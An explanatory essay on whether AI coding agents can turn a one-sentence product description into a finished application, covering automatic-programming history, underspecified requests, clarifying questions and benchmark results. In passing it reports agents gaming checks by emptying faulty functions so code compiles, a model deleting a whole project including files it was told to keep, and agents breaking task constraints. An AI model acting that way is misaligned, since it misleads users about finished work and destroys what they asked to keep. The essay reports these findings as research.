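# From a One-Sentence Product Description to a Finished Application: Whether AI Can Do It and What It Would Imply

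## What the question asks and where it comes from

The question is whether an AI system can take a one-sentence description of a product, in ordinary language, and produce a complete program that people can use. The answer depends a good deal on how the task is defined. Computer scientists pursued the idea for decades under the name automatic programming. Companies now sell tools that do some version of it for people who can't code, and forecasters have been predicting since 2021 when AI will manage the full version.

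In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tries out new AI models for his newsletter, One Useful Thing, typed "Balatro, but for the game of coin flips" into Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that lets its language models write and run programs. (Balatro is a video game built on poker hands.) The model, Claude Fable 5, made a playable game. Mollick added a couple of short follow-ups, along the lines of "make it better", and called the result "quite fun" in *what it feels like to work with mythos*. The model can't generate images, so it drew all the art with mathematics.

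A small game can get by with very little around it. Most applications can't. An application is a complete program that people use for a purpose, together with its interface, its stored data and the services that surround it. Google's *Launch your to-do web app with AI*, a tutorial for the company's AI Studio tool, goes through the parts one by one. Its prompt runs to three sentences. It asks for a to-do list where users sign in with a Google account, add tasks, tick them off and delete them, and where nobody can see anyone else's tasks. The tool then has to produce:

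- an interface, which is everything the user sees and touches: the login button, the list, the box for a new task;
- logic, the rules behind the buttons, such as what happens to a task when someone ticks it;
- a database, which keeps the tasks after the user closes the page;
- accounts, so that the program can tell one user from another, plus access rules that let people read and change only their own records;
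- hosting, meaning a computer on the internet that keeps the program running at a public address.

About a minute after the user clicks "Build", a card appears with a request to set up Firebase, Google's service for databases and logins. Once the user approves it with one click, the tool creates the database, turns on sign-in and writes the access rules. The user tries the application in a preview pane, presses a "Fix" button if something breaks, and clicks "Publish". The to-do list is on the web two to four minutes later.

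The software that builds the application is a coding agent, a language model that writes files, runs commands, reads the results and repeats until it stops. An agent runs and repairs its own code, which a chatbot leaves to a person. Under the instructions in *FullStack-Agent* (2026), one such agent must work out what the user wants, propose a plan, build it, and check the result against the request. Its target is a "substantially complete, and functional prototype".

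In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave an agent a single prompt and later read through the record of its work. The prompt was a paragraph about a team of thieving raccoons, with instructions to build the game in 3D without asking him for any design decisions. The agent wrote a title page, generated textures with an image model and built a basic version. It then opened the game in a browser, took screenshots, and found that the raccoon was invisible on a phone-sized screen. It fixed that and added a guard dog, which it tested by moving the player close to the dog to see what it did. Later tests showed that a picture appeared at twice its proper size on real phones and that a hidden page element intercepted every tap on the "next night" button. The agent fixed both problems.

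### How finished, and for which sentences

"Finished" can mean four things. An application *runs* if it starts. It *works* if it does what the user asked. It is *operable* if it is safe to run for real users, which includes security, privacy, recovery from failures and whether someone could repair it next year. It is *wanted* if people choose to use it.

An application that runs can appear to work when it doesn't. In *Full-stack vibe coding made easy*, Seroter (2026), who works at Google, asked his employer's AI Studio for an app to keep notes on his hotel stays. Within a few minutes, it produced one with a login and a form. After one repair, he could enter a stay and see it on the screen with a pin on a map. But when he checked the database, it had no records. The app seemed to be keeping the data in a temporary local copy. He asked the tool to save records properly, and it did, but to find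 the problem he had to know that there was a database and where to look for it. A user who didn't know this would have had good reason to think the app was finished.

Willison's raccoon game was technically impressive but dull. It was very easy to beat, and once the player had collected everything, there was nothing left to do but wait for dawn. It also missed part of the request, since the raccoon's teammates only stood beside a dumpster as decoration. Two days later he gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a game in which the player rescues the two crewmates and steals a golden sardine with their help. That autumn he asked a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, for a game about appreciating the differences between two trees, and added a second sentence telling it to make the game fun and beautiful. The model worked for three hours and seven minutes. Willison (2026), in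 *104 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, calls the result "quite compelling to play". One experienced developer's opinion of a small game is weak evidence about what the public wants, but it does supersede his verdict from August.

We also need to settle range, meaning the share of possible one-sentence product descriptions, from simple to very demanding, that a system can handle.

*An app where I tick off my daily habits and see how many days in a row I've kept them up.*

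*A system where the doctors and nurses in our hospital keep their patients' records.*

The second sentence is the shorter one. Here is roughly what each degree of "finished" would take.

| | Habit tracker | Hospital records system |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The page opens and shows a list | Staff can open it and log in |
| Works | Ticks are still there tomorrow and the count of days is right | Every allergy, prescription and test result goes to the right patient, on every ward |
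| Operable | Little to protect; a lost record is a nuisance | Stays up day and night, keeps records private as the law requires, exchanges data with laboratories and older systems |
| Wanted | One person keeps opening it | Hundreds of staff would rather use it than what they have, and the hospital will stake its patients on it |

A system could reach the bottom of the table's first column but get stuck near the top of the second. Two people who disagree about whether AI can build an application from a sentence may therefore both be right if they are thinking of different cells.

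Most of the examples in circulation resemble the habit tracker. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a test set for web application generators, sorts requests by how users phrase them. Its example of everyday language is a request for "a simple expense tracker to record daily spending, with a monthly total view". (Mollick's coin-flip prompt would fall under another category, requests by analogy to a familiar product.) When Business Standard explained the new tools in July 2026, its example was a fitness tracker with reminders, calorie counting and dark mode. People do use products like these, but thousands of similar ones already exist, and a failure has few consequences.

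### From automatic programming to vibe coding

The wish to automate programming is about as old as programming. In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant assemblers and compilers. An assembler turns short written instructions into the numeric code a machine executes, and a compiler does the same for statements much closer to ordinary mathematics. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, point out that nobody would use the term for such tools today, but it fitted then because the alternative was writing machine code by hand. They thought Fortran, an early language for scientific work, was arguably a bigger step than anything in the decades after it, since it let many scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer. Once a tool works reliably, people call it a compiler and use "automatic programming" for whatever is still out of reach.

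In the 1970s, people still could not program computers in plain English. *Imprecise Program Specification* (Balzer, 1975) described a University of Southern California project, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, to let experts in a field who were not programmers describe an application directly to a computer, preferably in natural language. Software was late, unreliable and expensive, and Balzer saw two possible remedies, which were to make trained specialists more productive or to automate enough of the work that people could do it without the training. He chose automation, with the aim of "eliminating, ultimately, the need for programmers".

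Balzer's plan had four phases. The system would first build a model of the user's field from what the user said, asking about anything it had inferred. It would turn the problem into a procedure, let the user confirm that it was the one they had in mind, and only then write efficient code. Balzer expected that testing and debugging would still be needed, because the system might misread the request. He also acknowledged that researchers had only a limited understanding of how people convey such things to one another, or of what a good model of a field would contain.

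Conversation in natural language turned out to be the obstacle. By 1992 Rich and Waters reported that it was far beyond the AI of the day and that research on automatic programming had largely left it alone. They had run a project at MIT called the Programmer's Apprentice, and had first set out their argument in a 1988 magazine article, *Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects*. The article criticized what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, the version an enthusiast might give. In this description, programming comes to an end because a user who knows only their own line of work can write a brief requirement (a statement, in the user's terms, of what the software should do), and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program that satisfies it.

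The system described would deal directly with end users, be general purpose, working equally well in any field, and be fully automatic. Rich and Waters held that a system could have any two of these features but not all three, mainly because understanding a brief request requires knowledge of the field, and a general-purpose system would need expert knowledge of every field. Every approach they knew of lacked one of the features. Better programming languages did not serve end users directly. Program generators worked directly with end users and were fully automatic, but each covered only one narrow field. Tools that assisted a programmer were not fully automatic. A University of Texas summary of the 1988 article lists the same three approaches.

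The language models that revived the idea began as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could produce fragments of working code from a description in English, and in 2021 OpenAI's Codex model and GitHub's Copilot, which ran on it, put that ability into programmers' editors. These tools supplied a few lines or a single function at a time, and a programmer had to fit the pieces together. Willison's example shows how much more models could do by 2026, when an agent built a game about raccoons on heists from a one-paragraph product description. GPT-3 had written that description in August 2022 from his one-sentence request.

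Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced a few days later. Karpathy described talking to the model, accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in until they went away. *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) defines the term strictly as building an application by telling a language model what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, all without looking at the code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complains that people now apply the term to everything from a weekend hack to disciplined engineering under human supervision. Fowler's narrower sense fits the one-sentence question better, because someone who types a sentence and hopes for an application is not going to read the code. According to Willison, coding agents became reliable enough for engineers' daily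 work in November 2025, and a similar change came for computer games in October 2026.

### The old promise and the current tools

Today's tools seem to have all three features of the cocktail party description at once. Anyone can instruct them in everyday English. A single tool can make a game, a recipe collection or a travel map without being prepared for the subject. The tools can also work alone for hours. Google launched its current version of AI Studio in March 2026, promising to turn prompts into "production-ready applications".

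Full automation appears to be the best-supported feature, at least for writing the code. In Google's tutorial, the user only has to make a few clicks to accept terms, pick a project and publish. Sources disagree on whether the product is then fit for real users. TechRadar's *How to vibe code your first website* describes the usual first result as close to functional but not ready for production, with hosting and security problems left for the user to fix. Fowler finds that such software often has faults in correctness, security and maintainability, and would use it only for disposable programs with a small audience. Google sells the tool, which is a reason to discount its description of the result. But Fowler's judgement dates from May 2026 and the models have advanced since, so the question needs measurements.

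The claim to serve end users also needs a closer look. Google's tutorial prompt includes the name of the database service and an explicit requirement that users see only their own records. Whoever wrote it already knew what can go wrong, as Seroter did when he looked for his hotel stays.

The largest project Mollick describes in One Useful Thing is research software for comparing human and AI judgements, which is well beyond a toy. The model built it in nine and a half hours, but Mollick had first asked it for a 19-page design document, and as an expert in the subject he found errors and omissions for it to correct. The project is still far less demanding than the hospital example.

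The last part of the description is a program that *satisfies* the requirement. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests something close to this. It gives models 100 written specifications of web applications, and an automated browser then tries to carry out 964 user tasks in the applications they build. That is nearly ten tasks per application, so someone had decided in advance, in some detail, what each one should do, whereas a person with a one-sentence description has decided very little of this.

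## Filling in what the sentence leaves out

A request is underspecified when it leaves open choices that the user would care about. Rich and Waters argued that even a careful user cannot avoid this, because a requirement can be brief only if it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent.

One example is a large company that needs a new accounting system. A manager, who probably knows only a little accounting, notices the need and writes a short, vague requirement. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed one, in accounting vocabulary, which other accountants can check. A systems analyst, who has to understand both fields, decides the overall structure of the program and writes a specification, a requirement detailed enough to build and test against. The specification uses programming vocabulary. A programmer then writes the code. The programmer can get by with little accounting, but if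 they know none, the system probably won't work. At each handoff, either the person giving the work knows some programming or the person receiving it knows some accounting.

A tool that builds applications from a sentence starts with what the manager wrote and has to produce what the programmer delivers, so it also has to do the work of the expert and the analyst.

Rich and Waters use a cash machine to show how much work it takes to fill in what a sentence leaves out. One sentence can describe a withdrawal: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and the machine pays out. But that sentence doesn't cover what the screens look like or how the customer chooses between accounts. Even with those details written down, the password check raises more questions: what the machine compares the password with, how the bank stops its own staff from misusing passwords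 if it keeps them all in one place, how quickly the answer must come back, and what happens if somebody has tampered with the card.

A complete requirement would also specify the right response to every error, such as when a customer mistypes, a machine breaks, the central computer fails or the line to it drops. The bank expects efficient code that other programmers can read and change. It also cares about the price and the delivery date, so somebody has to make trade-offs that are very hard to state in advance.

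The list has no end if the builder is an adversary looking for loopholes. Lawyers know that contracts, too, work only when both sides make an honest effort towards the same goal. A great deal can go unsaid if the builder makes reasonable assumptions in good faith, but that requires knowing what is reasonable in the field. Rich and Waters concluded that a brief description works only if the hearer knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker.

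Barstow (1984), in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, shows what such knowledge does. He worked for the oil services company Schlumberger on programs that interpret measurements from oil wells. In a typical program, only about a quarter of the calculating code carried out the central calculation, and the rest dealt with special situations, such as a result above 100%. One of his problems consists of seven equations in seven unknowns. A mathematician would simply solve them, but a specialist in well data splits the problem up differently, knowing that two of the equations are only rough approximations, which can't be seen from the equations themselves.

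In 1992 Rich and Waters saw no sign that AI would come close to expert knowledge of every field. Language models have weakened this part of their argument most. Models train on text about accounting, banking and oil wells, and in many fields they hold more knowledge than the person typing the sentence. But public text doesn't show which of a bank's computers holds the passwords, or which rules its staff ignore.

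Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models supply what a prompt omits. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a travel adviser should warn about the weather. The models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are far behind current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. The weakness on conditional requirements matters more, because special cases made up most of the code in Barstow's programs.

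### A hundred small choices

Suppose a product involves 100 yes-or-no choices that the user cares about. Can two people edit the same list? Does closing an account delete its records? When the request doesn't settle such a matter, the builder picks a default. If each default is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

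or about 0.6%. On average five are wrong. If each default is right with probability 0.99, the result is about 37%, with one wrong on average. A builder can be very good at guessing details and still almost never produce exactly what the user had in mind.

We can also ask how much the user still has to tell the builder. A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When a default is right with probability *p*, the choice leaves open

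H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.29 when *p* is 0.95. The 100 choices therefore leave about 29 bits that must come from the user, against 100 for a builder with no idea at all.

The number of questions needed to get those 29 bits depends on how the builder asks them. A question about a single default yields only 0.29 bits, since the answer is nearly always "yes, that's fine", and a builder that went through the defaults one at a time would have to ask about all 100. It is more efficient to show the user ten defaults together and ask if anything is wrong. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%, so the answer yields nearly one bit.

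Assuming that the choices are independent usually makes the task look harder than it is, because real choices are related. If all 100 depended on one fact, such as whether the app is for a family or a company, a builder who guessed that fact correctly 95% of the time would get the whole product right 95% of the time, and could settle all 100 choices by asking one question. Dependence can also make the task harder, because defaults that are sensible separately can conflict. Letting people post without an account is a sensible default, and so is letting a moderator ban repeat offenders, but bans are hard to enforce on people who don't need an account.

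The calculation also gives every choice the same weight, though most users would mind one wrong bank balance more than five slightly odd screens. The number 100 is only an illustration. With five choices, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, all five are right 77% of the time.

### Where the missing information comes from

Existing products can supply most of the missing details. To-do lists nearly always let people untick a task, and a model trained on the code of many such lists will include this feature without being told to.

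The drawback is that the products come out alike. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a light background for their site and 40% a dark one. If the builder knows nothing else about its users, always choosing light gives it the best chance of being right, but then every site it makes is light. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese website. Japanese web design tends to put a lot of information on a page, but the models produced a minimalist layout and justified it as a cultural preference.

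The same group tried six popular tools, and only Replit asked for more detail when a prompt was too short. They recommend "productive friction", in which the tool points out its assumptions and offers alternatives before it finishes. Users would then have to do some of the work they use these tools to avoid. Their paper analyzes risks and doesn't measure how similar the finished sites are, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

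Defaults can also change without notice. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart and found that, when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable output, the later version was 48% less likely to produce it. Such large drops were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A sentence that produces a good application today may produce a different one after the next update.

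Knowledge of the particular user can replace some of these general defaults. "Book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and the user's patience with layovers. In one test from *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees which flights a person chose in five earlier rounds and then predicts their choice among three new ones. For software, the equivalent is a record of earlier projects and decisions, which a new user with a new idea doesn't have. *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (Brooker, 2025) points out that a specification becomes context for later requests, so a team that has agreed what it means by "average" doesn't have to discuss it again.

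Whatever remains has to come from the user, through answers to questions or complaints about a first version. Rich and Waters thought there would always be complaints, since people start with only a vague idea and need to see something before they can say what they want. The blog post *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* goes further, arguing that most of today's applications have no clear standard of correctness at the start, and that people often discover it while they build, test and release the product. If that is right, some of the 29 bits don't exist yet when the user types the sentence, so no questionnaire could extract them.

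Showing the user a running first version is an efficient way to learn the rest. The user can look over dozens of defaults in a minute and mention only the ones they dislike, which is a larger version of the ten-at-once question from the calculation. But this covers only what the user can see, and users can't tell by looking at their own to-do list that strangers can read it too.

### When a question is worth asking

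Questions take up the user's time, so a builder needs a rule for when to ask. A simple one is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the default is wrong, *L* is the cost of the error and *c* is the cost of the question.

In the habit tracker example, the builder should choose whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday without asking the user. The builder may have a 40% chance of being wrong, but the user can change the setting in ten seconds, so the expected loss is four seconds. Reading and answering a question takes longer than that.

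Now suppose the request is for a clinic's booking system, and the builder is 95% sure that the clinic will never have a second branch that shares its patient records. If that is wrong, somebody has to restructure the database and move all the records, which might take 40 hours. The expected loss is two hours and asking takes a minute, so the builder should ask. It was much less sure about the day of the week, but had no reason to ask about that. A rule based only on confidence would have the builder ask about the day of the week and not about the second branch.

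Dong and colleagues give the general form. Let *V* be the expected payoff of the best action given the agent's current beliefs, and *V*′ the expected payoff of the best action after the user answers a question, averaged over the possible answers. The question's value is *V*′ − *V*. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts once no question's value exceeds its penalty. The simple rule follows if there are two options and the user always answers correctly, because the answer then removes the whole expected loss, *p* × *L*. A question is worth less if the user may misunderstand it, and a person who has never built software may have no useful answer to a question about databases.

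In tests of the method, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probabilities themselves. The tasks included a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passed a set threshold. None of the tasks involved building software, where it is harder to list the possible mistakes and judge how serious each would be.

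*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites evidence that the value of an answer depends on how far the work has progressed. The question about the second branch, for example, is most useful before the database exists. The paper also notes that an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. Extra questions can waste the user's time and, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), clutter the material the model works from with irrelevant or unusable answers.

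### What happened when agents could ask

In 2025, coding agents rarely asked clarifying questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of problems in existing software so that important details were missing. Agents worked with the full report, with the short one, or with the short one plus a simulated user who had the full text and could answer questions. Unless explicitly told to ask, the models mostly went ahead on the short report. When questions were compulsory, success rates rose by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its performance with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

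This has changed to some extent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of real use of its coding tool, Claude Code, which stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Even Anthropic's own staff still intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 that August, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

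Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, came closest to the situation of a person with a new product in mind. They made 100 tasks out of real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some starting files. It can question a simulated client who knows the full requirements, for as long as it likes, and then has to build the software alone. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every test. For two of the lower-scoring models, the researchers varied how much the agent could find out:

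| Share of tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before building | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Part of the first jump comes from how the programs are tested. Automatic tests have to start the program in a particular way and feed it data in a particular form, and an agent that can't ask has to guess both. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write a small library for hiding data, working from a short request. Its score rose from 0.17 to 0.67 when they told the model which modules the tests required. Many clients wouldn't care what a module is called, so they would probably accept the result more than 6% of the time.

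A second measurement in *SWE-Clar* largely avoids the problem. Before the agents built anything, Li and colleagues quizzed a copy of each one on what the client required, giving half marks for partial answers. The published gains imply that agents that asked the client no questions scored about 41% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (GLM-5.3 Flash). With questions, they scored 72% and 73%. The scores without questions are close to the 41.1% that Yang's group found for older models on very different tasks, though the two scales aren't the same. Jobs that pay $4,000 presumably involve more details that only the client knows than a typical habit tracker does.

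Asking questions closed only 50 to 60% of the gap between no information and full information, partly because agents didn't always understand the answers. Depending on the model, they misstated 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In the real Upwork conversations, nearly a third of the requirements missing from the first request didn't come up until after the first quarter of the exchange, perhaps too late to be caught by questions asked before building starts. The simulated client also had an answer to every question, which real clients don't.

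Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *ICAE-Bench*, using 480 projects in which agents started from a deliberately vague request. The vagueness lowered the agents' performance, and asking questions recovered only part of the loss. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden constraints didn't necessarily pass more tests, because they also had to remember what they had learned and build it into the program.

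A more serious limit is that an agent can ask only about gaps it notices. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) blurred or removed one kind of information at a time from 48 computer tasks, then ran five models in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points, a failure that is at least easy to notice. When constraints such as a rule against opening certain files were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

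The agents finished the job but broke the rules along the way. Huang and colleagues estimate that most of those violations would have remained even if users had fully answered every clarifying question the agents asked. The tasks were short, with a five-minute limit, so the figures don't carry over directly to whole applications. But the rule in Google's tutorial prompt that nobody may see anyone else's tasks is the same kind of constraint, and if a user leaves it out and the default is wrong, the to-do list still looks finished.

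Training may help here. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, uses tasks in which the gaps become apparent only during the work. The researchers rewarded a fairly small model for asking about real gaps and penalized needless questions. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of work.

### Whether a detailed specification is already a program

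Some critics think the approach is a mistake because ordinary language is the wrong tool for instructing machines. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s. He disputed the hope that users' lives would get easier if machines took on the work of understanding English. He argued that an interface adds the work of communicating across it to the work it divides between user and machine, so a worse interface can leave both with more to do.

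Dijkstra thought English was a worse interface than formal symbols because it makes errors hard to see. Formal symbols follow a few simple rules that automatically exclude many kinds of nonsense, whereas nonsense in English can sound sensible. For example, "Each customer gets one free trial" seems clear but leaves open whether a customer is a person, a household or an email address. He also argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, while the symbols of Descartes, Leibniz and others let schoolchildren do what had once taken a genius. He suspected that machines we could program in our native languages would be as hard to make as to use.

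Companies have since made the machines that Dijkstra doubted. Syme (2025) argues in *On Natural Language Programming* that "well-written" natural language is now enough to instruct computers, a qualification that partly supports Dijkstra. His point about hidden errors has held up better than his doubts about the machines. The missing constraints in *AM-Bench*, for example, are faults that nobody would spot by reading the request.

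Gabriella Gonzalez updates the argument in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to generate a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it, so the labour of programming remains. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited people to have their own agents build it. The specification lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes long passages of near-code. It is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from the specification in Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository.

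That was one attempt, in a less common language, with a model from early 2026. The figure of a sixth also counts against the conclusion because it suggests, though length is a crude measure, that even this very detailed document left most of the program to the agent's defaults.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a newsletter article, argues that a specification describes a set of possible programs, and code is one of them. A request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, for example, leaves open whether the tool should be a website or a phone app, and whether a mile is 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. The request is sufficient, however much it leaves out, if the person would be happy with any reasonable program that fits it. The requirement that the program be reasonable is the good faith that Rich and Waters asked for, and it rules out a converter that secretly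 mines cryptocurrency.

This seems right, and the dispute is then about particular requests and how likely the builder's defaults are to produce a program the user would reject. That is unlikely for a mileage converter, where good defaults make nearly all the detail unnecessary. It is likely for the cash machine, because so much depends on how one particular bank operates, and someone has to write that down in some form.

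Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, has a different answer to Dijkstra. He observes that almost all programs have always started from natural language, because customers and managers use it to say what they want. This works because developers apply common sense and then have a conversation about details, such as whether the customer wants the mean or the median. However, his argument defends natural language only as part of that conversation. He thinks the critics go wrong by imagining a single step from a messy request to a perfect program, but a one-sentence product description calls for that single step.

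In a later post, *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) adds that requirements conflict with one another and change as people use the software. He leaves the conflicts for people to resolve. In the accounting system, the sales department may want refunds to go out on one person's approval while the auditors insist on two. Even a builder who knew everything about accounting would not know which side the manager will take.

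## Building the whole application

Given a page of clear requirements, a coding agent can now build a small web application and get most of it right. On the *Vibe Code Bench* leaderboard of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 93.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 92.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 91.9%. The score is the average share of tests that a model's applications pass, where each test checks whether a user can complete a task in the running application, such as signing up and placing an order. Each application took Fable 5.2 about 41 minutes and cost about $22. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, scores 24.6% on the same leaderboard.

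In these from-scratch builds, the agent starts with no code instead of changing an existing program. It has to plan, choose a structure, write the files, install their dependencies, run the result, fix it and package it so that it starts on someone else's computer, and each step can fail in a different way.

### From the plan to the package

An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 one sentence asking for a tool to make old-fashioned video games, with editors for levels and characters and a way to play the result. In the first run, a single agent did everything. The tool looked right, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code that described them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the second run, a planning agent first expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features. Another agent built them, and a third tested the results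 and reported faults. This time the engineer could play the game, but only as far as a wall that was too high to jump over. The second run cost more than 20 times as much as the first.

The plan mainly affected how much got built. When the engineer later tried a newer model without the planning agent, the model started writing code at once and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer told the planning agent to keep to the product and the general design, because a wrong technical detail in the specification would carry over into the code.

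The agent also has to choose a structure: the programming framework, the libraries (ready-made code for common jobs) and the folder layout. A bad choice may not cause trouble until much later. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes early decisions that made a good result very unlikely. Better models noticed and corrected these decisions, while weaker ones let errors pile up until they gave up, or kept starting over. Gemini 2.5 sometimes deleted the whole project, including settings files it had explicit instructions to keep.

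The files an agent writes have to be consistent with one another. In a typical failure that Pan and colleagues found, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a file that relied on another it had never written, so the tests couldn't start. Consistency gets harder to maintain as the build goes on, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The engineer at Anthropic saw models lose coherence on long tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached its limit. One remedy was to start a fresh agent with a written handover from the last one, though Opus 4.5 mostly didn't need this.

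In its error analysis, *Vibe Code Bench* reports that most models at first got even the commands for installing components wrong. The best models needed two or three attempts, and the worst wasted a large part of their time on this step.

The agent then starts the application, and its parts have to connect to each other. For example, the page in the user's browser needs the address of the database. In this test the agent prepares the page before the program starts, so it has to supply the address during that preparation. Some agents supplied it only when the finished program started, which was too late. The weaker models often got stuck there or never found the cause. Krishnan saw GPT-5 run a command that never ends and wait for it until the time ran out.

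If the program fails, the agent reads the error message and attempts a repair. The easiest way to get rid of an error is to delete the code that causes it. Ran, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AppForge*, asked models to write Android apps and showed them the compilation errors. GPT-4.1 emptied the faulty functions instead of fixing them in 91% of tasks, and Kimi K2 did so in 65%. The apps then compiled but no longer did what the user had asked for. AppForge Bench's *Analyze Results* reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Error messages raised the share of apps that compiled, but the share that worked levelled off after a few rounds. An error message can show where a program broke, but it doesn't specify the missing behaviour, and some faults, such as the dead controls in the game tool, produce no message.

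Packaging comes last, and some agents never got to it. They kept changing files until the five-hour limit and handed in something that didn't start, which scored zero. Krishnan's team began warning agents when 30 minutes were left. Other agents submitted well before the limit with problems still unsolved.

Many of these stories involve models from 2025. By March 2026, the leading models had largely stopped failing at the mechanical steps. In that month's *Vibe Code Bench* paper, every application by the five best models started, while 14% of those by the five worst didn't. Among applications that started, missing features caused 47% of the failed workflows across all models. Broken logins and user roles caused another 20%, and 15% of the failures occurred because the application blocked something it should have allowed.

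### Why a whole application is harder than a function

Early tests of AI programming used single functions, short pieces of code that each do one job. A model that gets 99% of functions right looks nearly perfect. But suppose an application has 200 required behaviours and the builder gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 200 are right is

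0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

With a probability of 0.999 for each behaviour, the result is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82.

Hardly anyone would notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability on a single function. For the whole application, that difference raises the chance of a flawless result from about one in eight to about four in five. To reach a 90% chance, the builder could make only one error in roughly 1,900 behaviours.

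The builder doesn't have to reach such accuracy on the first attempt. If it gets 99% of behaviours right and then finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it ends up at 99.9%. Running and repairing the program therefore matters more for an application than for a function, provided the builder notices its errors. But poorly aimed repairs can make the program worse. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write its own tests and make a single round of repairs based on them, its score fell from 41.8% to 37.7%.

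As with defaults, errors here are not independent. A user is more likely to get an application that passes every test than if they were, and much more likely to get one that fails them all. In the March results, the five best models passed about 56% of the workflow tests, and each application had between nine and ten tests on average. If failures were independent, about 0.4% of applications would pass every test and about 0.05% would fail them all. In fact, 8.8% passed every test and 12.8% scored zero. Failures cluster because a broken login blocks everything behind it, and because some applications are harder than others.

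By the same rough calculation, if Fable 5.2 passes 93.8% of the tests and its failures are independent, about 54% of its applications pass every test. The true share is probably higher because clustering would raise it, but according to the leaderboard page, no model consistently delivers perfect applications.

Other tests show a similar gap between mostly right and entirely right. In Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets 81% of the way through long Android development tasks on average but fully solves only 40% of them. There are just 30 tasks, so the true rate of full solutions could be anywhere from 24% to 56%. In *ViBench*, which tested models from around the start of 2026, the best model produced a fully correct result on its first attempt 46% of the time. Models did better at adding features to a stable program than at building a new one, but seven of the nine did worse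 when extending code they had written themselves, which still contained their earlier mistakes.

The developers of an existing program have also already made many decisions, such as how it stores dates and what happens when two users pick the same name, and an agent that edits the code inherits them. This may be why models that perform similarly on repair tasks differ so much when they start from nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 by less than 3 percentage points on SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing problems in existing software, but by nearly 43 points on *Vibe Code Bench*.

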